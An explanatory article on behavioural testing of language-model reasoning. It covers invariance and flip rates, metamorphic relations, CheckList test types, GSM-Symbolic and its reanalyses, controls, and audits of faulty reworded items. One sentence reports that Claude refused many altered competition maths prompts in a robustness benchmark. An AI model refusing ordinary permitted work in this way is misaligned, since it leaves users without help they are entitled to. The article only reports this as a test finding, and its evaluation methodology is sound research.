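# Behavioural tests of AI reasoning: invariance, stability and recovery

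## What a behavioural probe is and why accuracy is not enough

A behavioural probe is a set of related tasks whose pattern of answers reveals one property of the reasoning behind them, without anyone looking inside the system. Researchers mostly apply such probes to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. For example, a probe might test whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, or whether it detects a mistake in its own working. The more familiar test is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. It produces a single accuracy figure, the percentage of questions the model got right. That figure is easy to produce and compare, but it is a poor guide to how a model reasons, because two models with the same accuracy can behave quite differently once the questions change a little.

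*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, April 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, on 350 short logic questions. Each model answered 98.9% of them correctly. One question gives the rule "if it is raining, the ground is wet", adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Gu and Chen then replaced the rule with its contrapositive, which swaps and negates the two halves to give "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The two rules are logically equivalent, so the answer is still yes. GPT-5.4 answered both versions correctly for 93.8% of the 290 questions that had a contrapositive version, and GPT-5.4-mini did so for only 72.4%.

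The original question is the base item. The contrapositive version is an equivalent variant, a changed version that has the same correct answer for the same reasons. Gu and Chen also asked whether the ground was *not* wet, which makes the correct answer no. This question is an altered variant, which looks much like the base item but requires a different response.

A flip occurs when a model answers the base item correctly but an equivalent variant wrongly. The flip rate is the share of correctly answered base items for which the model gets at least one equivalent variant wrong. GPT-5.4-mini missed at least one question in 80 of the 290 pairs. It got only four base items wrong in the whole set, so at least 76 of those 80 pairs are flips. For the contrapositive alone, the flip rate is about 27% for GPT-5.4-mini and 5 or 6% for GPT-5.4. Some rewordings cause fewer flips. When Gu and Chen put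 the question in the passive voice, both models got 98.7% of the pairs right.

### What a single figure conceals

Both models ran with their reasoning switched off. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. With reasoning effort set to high, the share of questions for which GPT-5.4-mini got all five versions right (the base item and four variants, one of them altered) rose from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% on the same measure with reasoning either off or on.

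With reasoning, GPT-5.4's score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. On those 250 "all" and "some" questions, it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time. Pooling the scores can make it look as if reasoning made no difference, so a consistency score can hide as much as an accuracy score if it combines enough different kinds of question.

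Comparing accuracy on the original and reworded questions doesn't show how many answers flip between right and wrong, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends. In the equivalent variant, they rephrased some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled the order. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the variants. But of 1,800 pairs, 278 went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right, so about a third of the answers changed.

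Some of those changes may have nothing to do with wording. Jiang and Zhai used the providers' default settings, under which a model picks its words partly at random, so the same question sent twice can get two different answers. This is called run-to-run variation. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, switched random sampling off and still found the pattern across 13 mostly older or smaller models. Accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points under paraphrase, while on some tests more than a fifth of the questions got a different grade. In the most striking case, Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small model, had exactly the same accuracy on a test of common misconceptions, but the grade changed on 23% of the questions. For GPT-4.1 on school arithmetic, the grade changed on 3%. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) also reports no detectable change in accuracy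 for four systems that read pathology slides, although 8 to 23% of their answers changed.

Accuracy is probably enough to choose between a strong model and a weak one. In *FormInv* (2026), a test built on restatements of mathematical theorems, accuracy and sensitivity to rewording correlated at −0.965 across nine models, so more accurate models were generally less affected by the wording. Accuracy is a less reliable guide when the scores are close, as they were for the two GPT-5.4 models. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle the next rewording. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86% accurate on the theorems but inconsistent on half of them.

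Better models also tend to fail only on harder problems, so a tester has to look for failures there. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort got both problems right or both wrong in 99.4% of Jiang and Zhai's pairs for lines of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the variants, but the longest problems were also presented differently, so length may not be the only reason.

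Consistency can't replace accuracy, because a system that always answers yes never changes its answer. Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 75.3% of the eight-person pairs, but its average agreement across all line lengths was zero after correcting for the agreement expected from its general leaning towards yes or no. A probe therefore needs to check that answers are correct as well as matching, and to include altered variants that catch a system giving the same answer whatever the question.

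### Testing when nobody has the answer

In all these examples the tester knew the right answer. Often nobody does, a problem software engineers faced long before language models existed. They call a source of right answers a test oracle, and Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to manage without one. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points in a network too large for anyone to check the result by hand. If the links run both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester runs the program in both directions and compares the results. The tester can also pick any stop on the reported route and check that the shortest distance from A to that stop, plus the shortest distance from there to B, equals the original total.

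A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. In the general form that Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use, it is an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

The test specifies how the inputs x₁ to xₙ are related and how the outputs of the system under test, f(x₁) to f(xₙ), must then be related. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers must be equal. If the outputs violate the required relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Passing proves much less, because a system that makes the same mistake on both inputs also passes.

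The method works even on systems that outperform every human, because people can tell that two inputs should get the same answer even when nobody knows what that answer is. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, and compared the engine's evaluations of the original and transformed boards on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

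The method is less reliable for language than for chess, because testers can be certain of the relation between two boards but not between two sentences. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations from the research literature, and the models violated the expected relation in 18% of them on average. The researchers then read 937 of the violations by hand and found that only around 60% were real faults. A swapped synonym can change the meaning of a sentence enough to change the right answer, in which case the model is right to answer differently.

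### CheckList and its three test types

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to language systems with a method called CheckList. The tester lists the capabilities a task needs, such as handling negation or the order of events, and tries to write three types of test for each.

A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple questions with known answers that test one skill. A reasoning question might be "Ann is taller than Bo, and Bo is taller than Cy. Is Ann taller than Cy?" An invariance test changes something that should make no difference and requires the same output. If Ann is renamed Dana throughout, the answer must still be yes. A directional expectation test changes something that matters and specifies which way the output must move. For example, if a shopper buys one more item, the bill must not go down. Invariance and directional tests check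 metamorphic relations and need no answer key.

Early behavioural tests revealed differences between models that benchmark accuracy had missed. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the time, which had been trained to decide whether two questions are duplicates. They scored 91.1% and 91.3% on the standard benchmark. But on pairs in which one question was about someone's life before taking a job and the other was about their life afterwards, BERT got every pair wrong and RoBERTa got every pair right.

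Testers still use the three types, now also on AI "judges", the models that grade other models' output. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, warn that the expected direction of a score change depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may well raise a score for coverage.

### The other kind of probe

"Probe" has a second meaning in AI research. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says its purpose is to find out whether the activations encode a particular piece of information, such as a word's part of speech. This kind of probe can be called an activation probe to distinguish it from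 a behavioural probe.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built a probe for open reasoning models, including several distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each reasoning trace into chunks that contained an intermediate answer, recorded the activations at the end of each chunk, and trained a small network to predict from them whether that answer was right. Stopping the model once the probe gave a high probability that an answer was right cut the generated text by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. So the activations held information about correctness that the models did not fully use.

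To test the same ability with a behavioural probe, the tester would plant a wrong intermediate answer in the trace, let the model continue, and see whether the final answer came out right. That shows what the model does with an error, which an activation probe alone can't show, because information can sit in the activations without affecting the output. But as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one soundly and the other by a brittle shortcut. A behavioural probe can separate them only if it includes an item on which the shortcut fails. A large practical advantage of behavioural probes is that they need no access to the network's internals, which users of commercial models often lack.

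### Six properties to test

Before running a test, the tester has to write down what a good response would be. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, does this for each kind of change to a question. The model should give the same answer if the change is a typo or padding, and should refuse or give a warning if the change has made the question unanswerable. The table defines a good response for six properties.

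| Property | What a system with this property does | Tiny example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | It gives the same answer to equivalent versions of a problem. | "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and the answer stays the same. |
| Resistance to damaged input | It copes with noise and padding, and points out when something essential is missing. | "A train travels 60 km in 2 huors" still gives 30 km/h; with the time deleted, the system asks for it. |
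| Stability | It keeps a correct answer across repeated runs and when a user objects without giving a reason. | It answers 56 to 7 × 8, the user writes "Are you sure?", and it still answers 56. |
| Recovery | It reaches the correct answer after someone has placed an error or distraction in its reasoning. | The tester changes a line of the trace to "7 × 8 = 54", and the final result is right anyway. |
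| Handling of rival hypotheses | It looks for evidence that would separate one explanation from another. | Told that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, it tries 1, 2, 3 to separate "even numbers" from "rising numbers". |
| Strategy switching | It drops a method once feedback shows that the method has stopped working. | Sorting cards by colour stops earning "correct", so it tries sorting by shape. |

The number and card examples are small versions of psychologists' rule-discovery and card-sorting tasks. A wrong answer on any row can have several causes, such as a misread word or a badly formatted reply, so the tester needs items that can distinguish between them.

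Testers most easily confuse invariance with stability, because both concern whether an answer stays the same when it should. Invariance concerns changes to the wording, while the repeated-run part of stability concerns running the same wording again. GPT-5-mini's 592 changed answers on the ordering puzzles count against its invariance only to the extent that they exceed the number that would have changed if the original wording had been run twice.

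## Choosing a property and writing down what each explanation predicts

A wrong answer can have several causes. Before writing any test items, the tester therefore chooses one property and a change that should affect only that property, then lists the other possible causes of a failure and writes down what results each would produce.

"Reasoning" is too broad a property to test. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in a survey also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish core tasks, which aim to test a single type of reasoning, from integrated tasks, which need several types at once. Even a school word problem requires a model to read the text, choose the operations and do the sums. A usable property is narrower, for example that the model chooses the same operations whatever the numbers are. The tester can then work out what to change (only the numbers) and what counts as a failure (choosing different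 operations, but not making an arithmetic mistake).

### Five explanations for one failure

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They generated 50 new versions of each problem, and most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on these than on the originals. Gemma2-9B, a small open model, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning, which is one of at least five possible explanations.

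Here is a problem adapted from one of theirs. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number. How many does he have? The answer is 190. A tester can change it in four ways:

- **Rewording:** "Sunday's harvest was twice Friday's."
- **Renaming:** Oliver becomes Priya, and the kiwis become plums.
- **New numbers of equal size:** 36 and 71, which makes the answer 179.
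- **Larger numbers:** 4,417 and 58,263, which makes the answer 71,514.

The tester can also score the replies by meaning, by reading the working instead of just comparing the last number with the answer key. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that solved the original.

| Why the model failed | Rewording | Renaming | New numbers, equal size | Larger numbers | Scoring by meaning |
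|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had recalled a known solution | Small drop or none | Small drop or none | Large drop, sometimes with the old answer, 190 | Large drop, about the same as for equal size | Still wrong |
| It relied on surface wording | Large drop | Small drop or none | No drop | No drop | Still wrong, with the wrong operations |
| It can't do the harder arithmetic | No drop | No drop | No drop | Large drop | Right operations, wrong sum |
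| It read the text in another reasonable way | Drop only where the new text is ambiguous | No drop | No drop | No drop | Right for that reading, so the drop disappears |
| Random or scoring error | Small drop | Small drop | Small drop | Small drop, or more if the scoring program misreads long numbers | Scoring errors disappear, random ones remain |

The column for new numbers of equal size is the most useful, because only recall predicts a large drop there. A drop on larger numbers can't distinguish recall from weak arithmetic unless the tester compares it with the result for numbers of equal size. Renaming does very little to distinguish the explanations, since recall and reliance on wording are both consistent with a small drop or none.

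A large drop in accuracy after rewording could mean that the model relies on surface wording or that the variant is badly written. For example, if the tester had written "on Sunday he picks twice as many", a model could reasonably double Saturday's number and answer 218. The tester would discover this problem only by scoring the answer against the meaning of the reworded question.

Random error produces roughly the same drop in every column and when the tester reruns the original unchanged, so the design needs to include that rerun. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that different kinds of harmless change, even replacing spaces with tabs, had small and largely interchangeable effects. This pattern looks more like random error than a weakness to any one kind of change.

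### The explanations applied to GSM-Symbolic

Accuracy stayed close to the original level when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, and fell further when they changed the numbers. According to the table, the main explanations for this pattern are recall and weak arithmetic. The researchers played down arithmetic, arguing that the range of numbers had not grown significantly.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in the new versions were systematically larger. They re-tested 20 of the open models, all small by current standards. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight, and allowing for the size of the numbers removed the effect in four of those.

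They then varied the worked examples in the prompt to look for a cause in each of the eight models. Phi-2's drop persisted after rewording but disappeared when the model wrote code for a computer to run, which points to arithmetic as the cause. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the examples listed every quantity under a heading, so that model may have been assigning numbers to the wrong things. Learned patterns were the best remaining explanation for only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, and Długosz and colleagues concede that even these two may instead have been sensitive to the format of the prompt.

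The larger-numbers column is also harder to interpret than it looks. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers in 100 GSM8K problems, first with others of the same length and then with larger ones in five steps up to the millions. For each wrong answer, they had GPT-4o translate the model's working into a short program, which they then ran. If the program produced the right answer, the method was sound and the model had made a calculation or copying mistake. Otherwise, they counted a logical error.

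For Gemma 2 2B, arithmetic slips rose from 3.6% of answers with same-length numbers to 37.2% with the largest. But logical errors also rose, from 24.3% to 38.5%, even though the problems still needed the same method. So a drop in accuracy with larger numbers doesn't prove that arithmetic alone is at fault. The models also got many of the failed calculations right when Shrestha and colleagues posed them on their own, so the difficulty may lie in doing arithmetic in the middle of a word problem. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no upward trend in either kind of error.

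The same experiment provides results for the equal-size numbers column. Compared with the original problems, logical errors rose by about six percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and one for GPT-4o, and fell by about two for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini. Recall may explain part of Gemma's increase. The smaller differences mean little because there were 100 original problems, so one percentage point is one problem.

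The explanation that the model read the text differently matters most for another GSM-Symbolic test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause meant to be irrelevant. In the kiwi problem, five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and o1-mini subtracted them. GPT-4o's accuracy on the test fell to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with newly written clauses on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and accuracy again fell sharply. But GPT-5.5, as an auditor, judged only 117 of the 945 clauses (12%) to be irrelevant, and on those the drop was between 0 and 2 points. A second auditor kept 36% of the clauses, and there was no significant drop on those either. The audits show that much of the original effect could come from a reasonable guess that a questioner includes details like the kiwis' size for a reason. They don't show that current models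 resist every distraction, because the auditors may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore.

### Controls

A control rules out other explanations for a result. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that every targeted change needs a matched control, meaning a change of comparable length without the relevant content. For the clause about small kiwis, the control could be an equally long remark about the weather. If both remarks lower accuracy by the same amount, the extra length is a more likely cause than the number in the kiwi clause.

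*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and language models on conditional ("if") sentences in several languages, and included control items. The models did as well as people on the control items and did worse only on items that required working out what a speaker meant. A general difficulty with the language or the answer format therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

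Testers also often restrict the analysis to base items that the model can solve, since a model can't flip on a problem it never got right. This creates its own bias. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any run, and the tester keeps the 80 or so that it solves on the first run. On a second run, the model will get about 16 of those 80 wrong, giving a flip rate of 20% even though the problems haven't changed.

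*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, used in a competition to predict which answers will stay correct when the problem is rewritten. A problem counts only if the model solved the original on every attempt. The competition labels a problem robust if accuracy falls by at most 10 points under the most damaging kind of rewrite and fragile if it falls by at least 25, and excludes those in between. Even under this rule, it is safer to rerun the selected originals and compare the rewrites with the new runs.

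Restriction also leaves each model with the problems that are easy for it, so two models may face different sets. The tester can't correct for this by assuming that easy problems are more robust, because that pattern held in one small sample and reversed in another. Ishraq and colleagues predicted robustness from difficulty, treating easier problems as more robust, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions scored 0.88 on 34 cases from competition problems, using four small open models, but 0.35 on 137 cases from the MATH benchmark, using one of those models.

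Another control is to check whether the model used the changed numbers. In the kiwi problem, the tester can look for 36 and 71 in the working. A reply that still uses 44 and 58 suggests that the model recalled the original problem, while one that copies the new numbers but adds them wrongly suggests an arithmetic error.

Ishraq and colleagues ran a similar test on 164 competition problems with an added contradiction, where the right response is to report that no solution exists. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never flagged the contradiction in 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B reached its output limit in 79% of its attempts. Both models failed to report the contradiction, but Skywork apparently overlooked it, while Qwen may have been struggling with it. Skywork's original answers don't prove recall, because a model that ignores the new premise and solves the rest gets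 the same answer.

Finally, a tester can cross two factors, which means testing every level of one with every level of the other. For example, the kiwi problem can have old or new wording and small or large numbers, giving four versions. If the new wording lowers the score by five points with small numbers and by 25 with large ones, each difficulty makes the other worse, which testing either change alone would not reveal.

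Much of the reversal that Ishraq and colleagues found probably arose because difficulty and kind of rewrite were not crossed. On MATH, one kind of rewrite determined most of the labels, and it had been applied to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. The effect of difficulty was therefore mixed up with the effect of the rewrite.

Some tasks already separate two factors. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Larger shifts take more steps to undo, but a shift of 13 is especially common online because forums use it to hide spoilers. A model that works step by step should get worse as the shift grows, while one that relies on memory should do unusually well at 13. Researchers can also cross factors, such as task and error size, when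 they plant errors in a reasoning trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the task mattered far more than the size of the error for Gemma-2-9B-IT.

### Ceilings, floors and the X-RAY items

A probe can't detect a difference if the items are too easy or too hard. *X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eight scored near the ceiling on original GSM8K problems, between 97% and 99%. On harder versions, their scores ranged from 66.3% for GPT-4o to 80.5% for o4-mini.

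A model with a low score has few points to lose, so a small drop can be a large share of its correct answers. Gemma 2B fell from 11.0% to 8.2% on GSM-Symbolic, losing a quarter of its correct answers. Gemma2-9B fell by eight points, but that was about a tenth of its correct answers.

High accuracy also makes a model look consistent. If errors fall at random, a model with 99% accuracy answers all five versions of a problem correctly 95% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy only 33%. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* therefore compares robustness with a random baseline that depends on accuracy. Models exceed this baseline by an average of 43 points on a set of film reviews and 63 points on a set of yes-or-no questions, so accuracy alone doesn't explain their consistency.

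The remedy is a graded series of items, so that every model has some that it usually solves and some that it usually fails. X-RAY builds such a series by varying one structural feature at a time. A language model first translates a problem into formal constraints that a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them, can process. Gao and colleagues then describe the problem by four quantities:

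- how many conditions must hold at once
- how deeply the steps are nested
- how strongly the conditions depend on each other through shared variables
- how long a chain of steps leads to the answer

They raise one of these while holding the others fixed. Before a version goes to the model under test, the solver confirms that it has exactly one answer.

In one of their problems, the task is to count the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. A second version also requires the digits to add up to a prime number, and a third adds the condition that the digits never decrease from left to right. These conditions only narrow the original set of 28 solutions, whereas adding a third value of stamp to a problem about postage changes how the parts of the problem fit together. GPT-4o's performance fell quickly on the postage problem but did not fall steadily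 as digit conditions were added. Gao and colleagues conclude that models handle conditions that narrow the solutions better than changes to a problem's structure. The evidence would be stronger if both kinds of change had been made to the same problem.

Checking a problem with a solver doesn't guarantee that only the intended feature has changed. The digits of any number divisible by 3 add up to a multiple of 3, and the only prime multiple of 3 is 3. The second version of the digit problem therefore has just one number left to count, which makes it easier than the first for a model that uses this shortcut. The shortcut disappears with divisors such as 2 or 5, and Gao and colleagues vary the divisor. The failures may also come from something other than the feature under test. Gao and colleagues read 100 of o4-mini's wrong answers by hand and found that 34 were plain calculation errors.

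### Fixing predictions and exclusions in advance

The tester should date and store the table of predictions before the first run, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits results already seen. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* asks researchers to state which outcome would count against their preferred hypothesis. For the kiwi problem, a tester who suspects recall might write that it will count against recall if the score drops by less than five points from a fresh run of the originals when the numbers are swapped for others of equal size.

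Ishraq and colleagues list twenty hypotheses that they tested and rejected, mostly against criteria fixed in advance. Several had looked strong at first, with scores of 0.73 to 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score for one fell from 0.735 to 0.545 on a separate set of problems. Most of the tests were too small to show that the hypotheses were false, but without the fixed criteria some might well have been published as findings.

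The plan should also name the method of analysis. Długosz and colleagues first used a simpler statistical method, which flagged two more models than the method they reported. They switched partly because reviewers asked for further checks, and they disclosed the change. But a tester who can choose the method after seeing the results can influence how many models fail.

Testers also need to set exclusion rules in advance, especially for empty replies, unfinished replies and ambiguous items. If Ishraq and colleagues had dropped unfinished replies, they would have lost 79% of their data on how Qwen3.5-4B handles contradictions. Counting those replies as failures makes the model look unable to detect a contradiction, though it might have finished with a larger text allowance. Either rule is defensible if the tester chose it before seeing the results.

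## Testing invariance: writing equivalent versions of a problem and checking them

Writing the equivalent variants is most of the work in an invariance test. A small mistake in rewriting a problem can change its correct answer, and a model that answers both versions correctly then looks inconsistent.

### Kinds of equivalent change

Some changes follow rules that guarantee the meaning stays the same. Renaming a variable throughout an equation can't affect the solution, provided the new name isn't already in use. "√x ≥ 0" and "0 ≤ √x" state the same comparison in opposite directions, and "n mod n" and "n % n" are two notations for the same remainder. A tester can apply such changes in bulk. They test something fairly specific, such as whether a model keeps track of what each symbol stands for.

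Reordering sentences is safe only if each sentence makes sense on its own. In the kiwi problem, "on Sunday he picks double Friday's number" can go anywhere, but "on Sunday he picks double that number" depends on the sentence before it.

Using a synonym, replacing a term with its definition or translating a problem can change its meaning, depending on the context, so somebody has to check each version. "Modulus", for example, can mean a remainder or an absolute value. In *FormInv*, Claude Sonnet accepted that any natural number divided by itself leaves a remainder of zero, but rejected a version that used "modulus" instead. Replacing "prime" with "divisible only by 1 and itself" wrongly includes the number 1, because a prime number has exactly two positive divisors. Replacing a term with its definition tests knowledge as well as reasoning, because a model can't recognise a definition it never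 learned. Translation changes every word, so it is the broadest of these tests and the hardest to check.

### Ways to produce the variants

The most dependable way to write equivalent versions of a problem is to have a program substitute text by a fixed rule. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. OpenAI's o3 model proposed new names for the variables, and a program rejected any name already in use and substituted the rest. In four versions of one problem, V, which stood for a volume, was renamed "volume", an unrelated noun ("calendar"), a misleading term ("surfacearea") and a random string ("mnbvcxza"). Because only the names changed, nobody had to check that each version still meant the same thing.

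Across 18 models, the descriptive names made no clear difference to accuracy, and the others lowered it by a few points. Accuracy fell further when a problem's setting and answer changed but the plan of the proof stayed the same. o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6% on these versions, which are not equivalent variants. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 other fixed text changes to competition problems. Frontier models mostly kept their accuracy, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts, while some open models lost much of theirs.

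Templates, like those behind GSM-Symbolic, are just as mechanical and can generate thousands of versions, but every version has the same wording.

Formal rewriting can change the logic of a problem as well as its labels. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) started from logic puzzles already translated into symbols. They edited one operator at a time, used a solver to compute the new answer, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate the edited puzzle back into English. They kept edits that left the final answer unchanged. On one set of puzzles, Gemma3-27B's accuracy went from 81.2% to 82.1% after two edits, though individual answers changed in both directions.

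The solver ensures that an edited puzzle keeps the same answer, but the edit can still change the puzzle's meaning. For example, if the question is about another book, "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" can become "The blue book is to the left of the yellow book" without changing the answer. The new puzzle describes a different arrangement of books, so a model may need different steps to solve it. A tester who wants equivalent variants can use the same method with stricter edits, such as replacing a rule with its contrapositive, and have the solver confirm that the old and new versions imply each other.

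A language model can make almost any kind of change, cheaply and in natural prose, but its output needs the most checking. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and then filtered them in three ways:

- They dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.
- GPT-4.1-mini judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information.
- A separate, smaller model checked that each version implied the other.

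People then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. The few per cent of doubtful pairs matter for strong models because these models change so few answers. Faghih and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing a model's original answer with its most common answer across all the paraphrases, so one bad paraphrase rarely changes the result. This comparison gave the 3% for GPT-4.1 on school arithmetic. The model's grade differed between at least two versions on 15% of the questions, but a single faulty paraphrase is enough to put a question in that group.

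Experts can also write or correct the variants by hand. For *PolyMath* (2025), a multilingual maths test, GPT-4o drafted the translations and language experts corrected them, because the drafts contained too many errors to use uncorrected. For *MathAdv* (2026), mathematicians wrote equivalent versions of theorems for models to prove. Most models had more cases where they solved only the original than cases where they solved only the variant. If rewording only added noise, the two outcomes should be about equally common, so the imbalance is useful evidence that rewording does more than that, but it rests on a handful of problems per model.

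### FormInv's eight families

*FormInv*, by Nishal Thomas and Noel Thomas, combines most of these changes in one test. It starts from 103 true theorems in the library of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, and the tested models had to answer TRUE or FALSE. The main results cover nine models and 366 statements from 50 of the theorems.

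The table lists the eight families of change, with illustrative examples. The failure rates are averages for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.

| Family | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and sentence structure | "is always nonnegative" becomes "is never negative" | 5.3% |
| Quantifier wording | "for every n" becomes "whatever n is" | 4.0% |
| Active and passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
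| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" | 4.0% |
| Connectives | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Direction of a comparison | "√x ≥ 0" becomes "0 ≤ √x" | 8.3% |
| Unpacked definition | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
| Other mathematical terms | "a divides b" becomes "b is a multiple of a" | 7.3% |

Lean had checked the original theorems but not the rewordings. For those, Thomas and Thomas relied on algebra software, fixed patterns and human reading. An expert read every item in the last two families, but only a sample of the simpler ones.

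### Finding faulty variants

Many of the statements with reworded connectives were wrong, so the models' striking apparent weakness on connectives may come partly from these errors. For example, if a number divides both m and n, it also divides m + n. GPT-4o reworded this one-way theorem as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each", which is false because 3 divides 4 + 2 but divides neither 4 nor 2. Three of the models correctly answered FALSE but were marked wrong under the answer key.

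Thomas and Thomas used a simple audit to look for faulty variants, flagging any that at least six of the nine models failed while passing the original. Two people also read 15 of the connective rewordings and found 7 faulty, all of which the audit had flagged. The two readers at first agreed only moderately on the 30 items they read in total, and they settled their differences by discussion. Removing the faulty items cut the failure rate for connectives from 22% to about 11%, so around half the apparent weakness came from errors in the test.

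They then applied the audit to MathCheck, a published benchmark that also used a language model to restate school maths problems. With a panel of four models, the audit flagged 4 of the 129 groups of problems. Removing those groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

| Model | Groups with every version correct, of 129 | After removing 4 groups, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
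| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

Counts worked out from the published percentages show that a few answers were enough to change the order of the models. Neighbouring models were one group apart, and only GPT-4o lost any correct answers, three in all. A new set of problems would probably have changed a ranking this close too.

The audit may also have removed fair questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. In one flagged group, a wordy restatement led the other three models to report how far a throw travelled (1,200 feet) instead of how far outside a danger zone the thrower stood (200 feet). GPT-4o answered 200. If the restatement was merely hard to follow, GPT-4o read it correctly and the audit removed a fair question. The audit can't distinguish a faulty variant from a valid one that most models get wrong, so a person has to read whatever it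 flags.

The audit also misses faults that don't change the models' answers. When Thomas and Thomas inspected 40 of the MathCheck groups by hand, they found four faulty restatements that it had not flagged. One replaced "four times as old" with "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old, but the models still gave the expected answer.

A similar check overturned a finding that models do worse at maths in some languages than in others. MGSM is a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French. When most strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and tested whether the models could then solve it. One German version had changed "every second glass"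 to "each additional glass", which alters the price.

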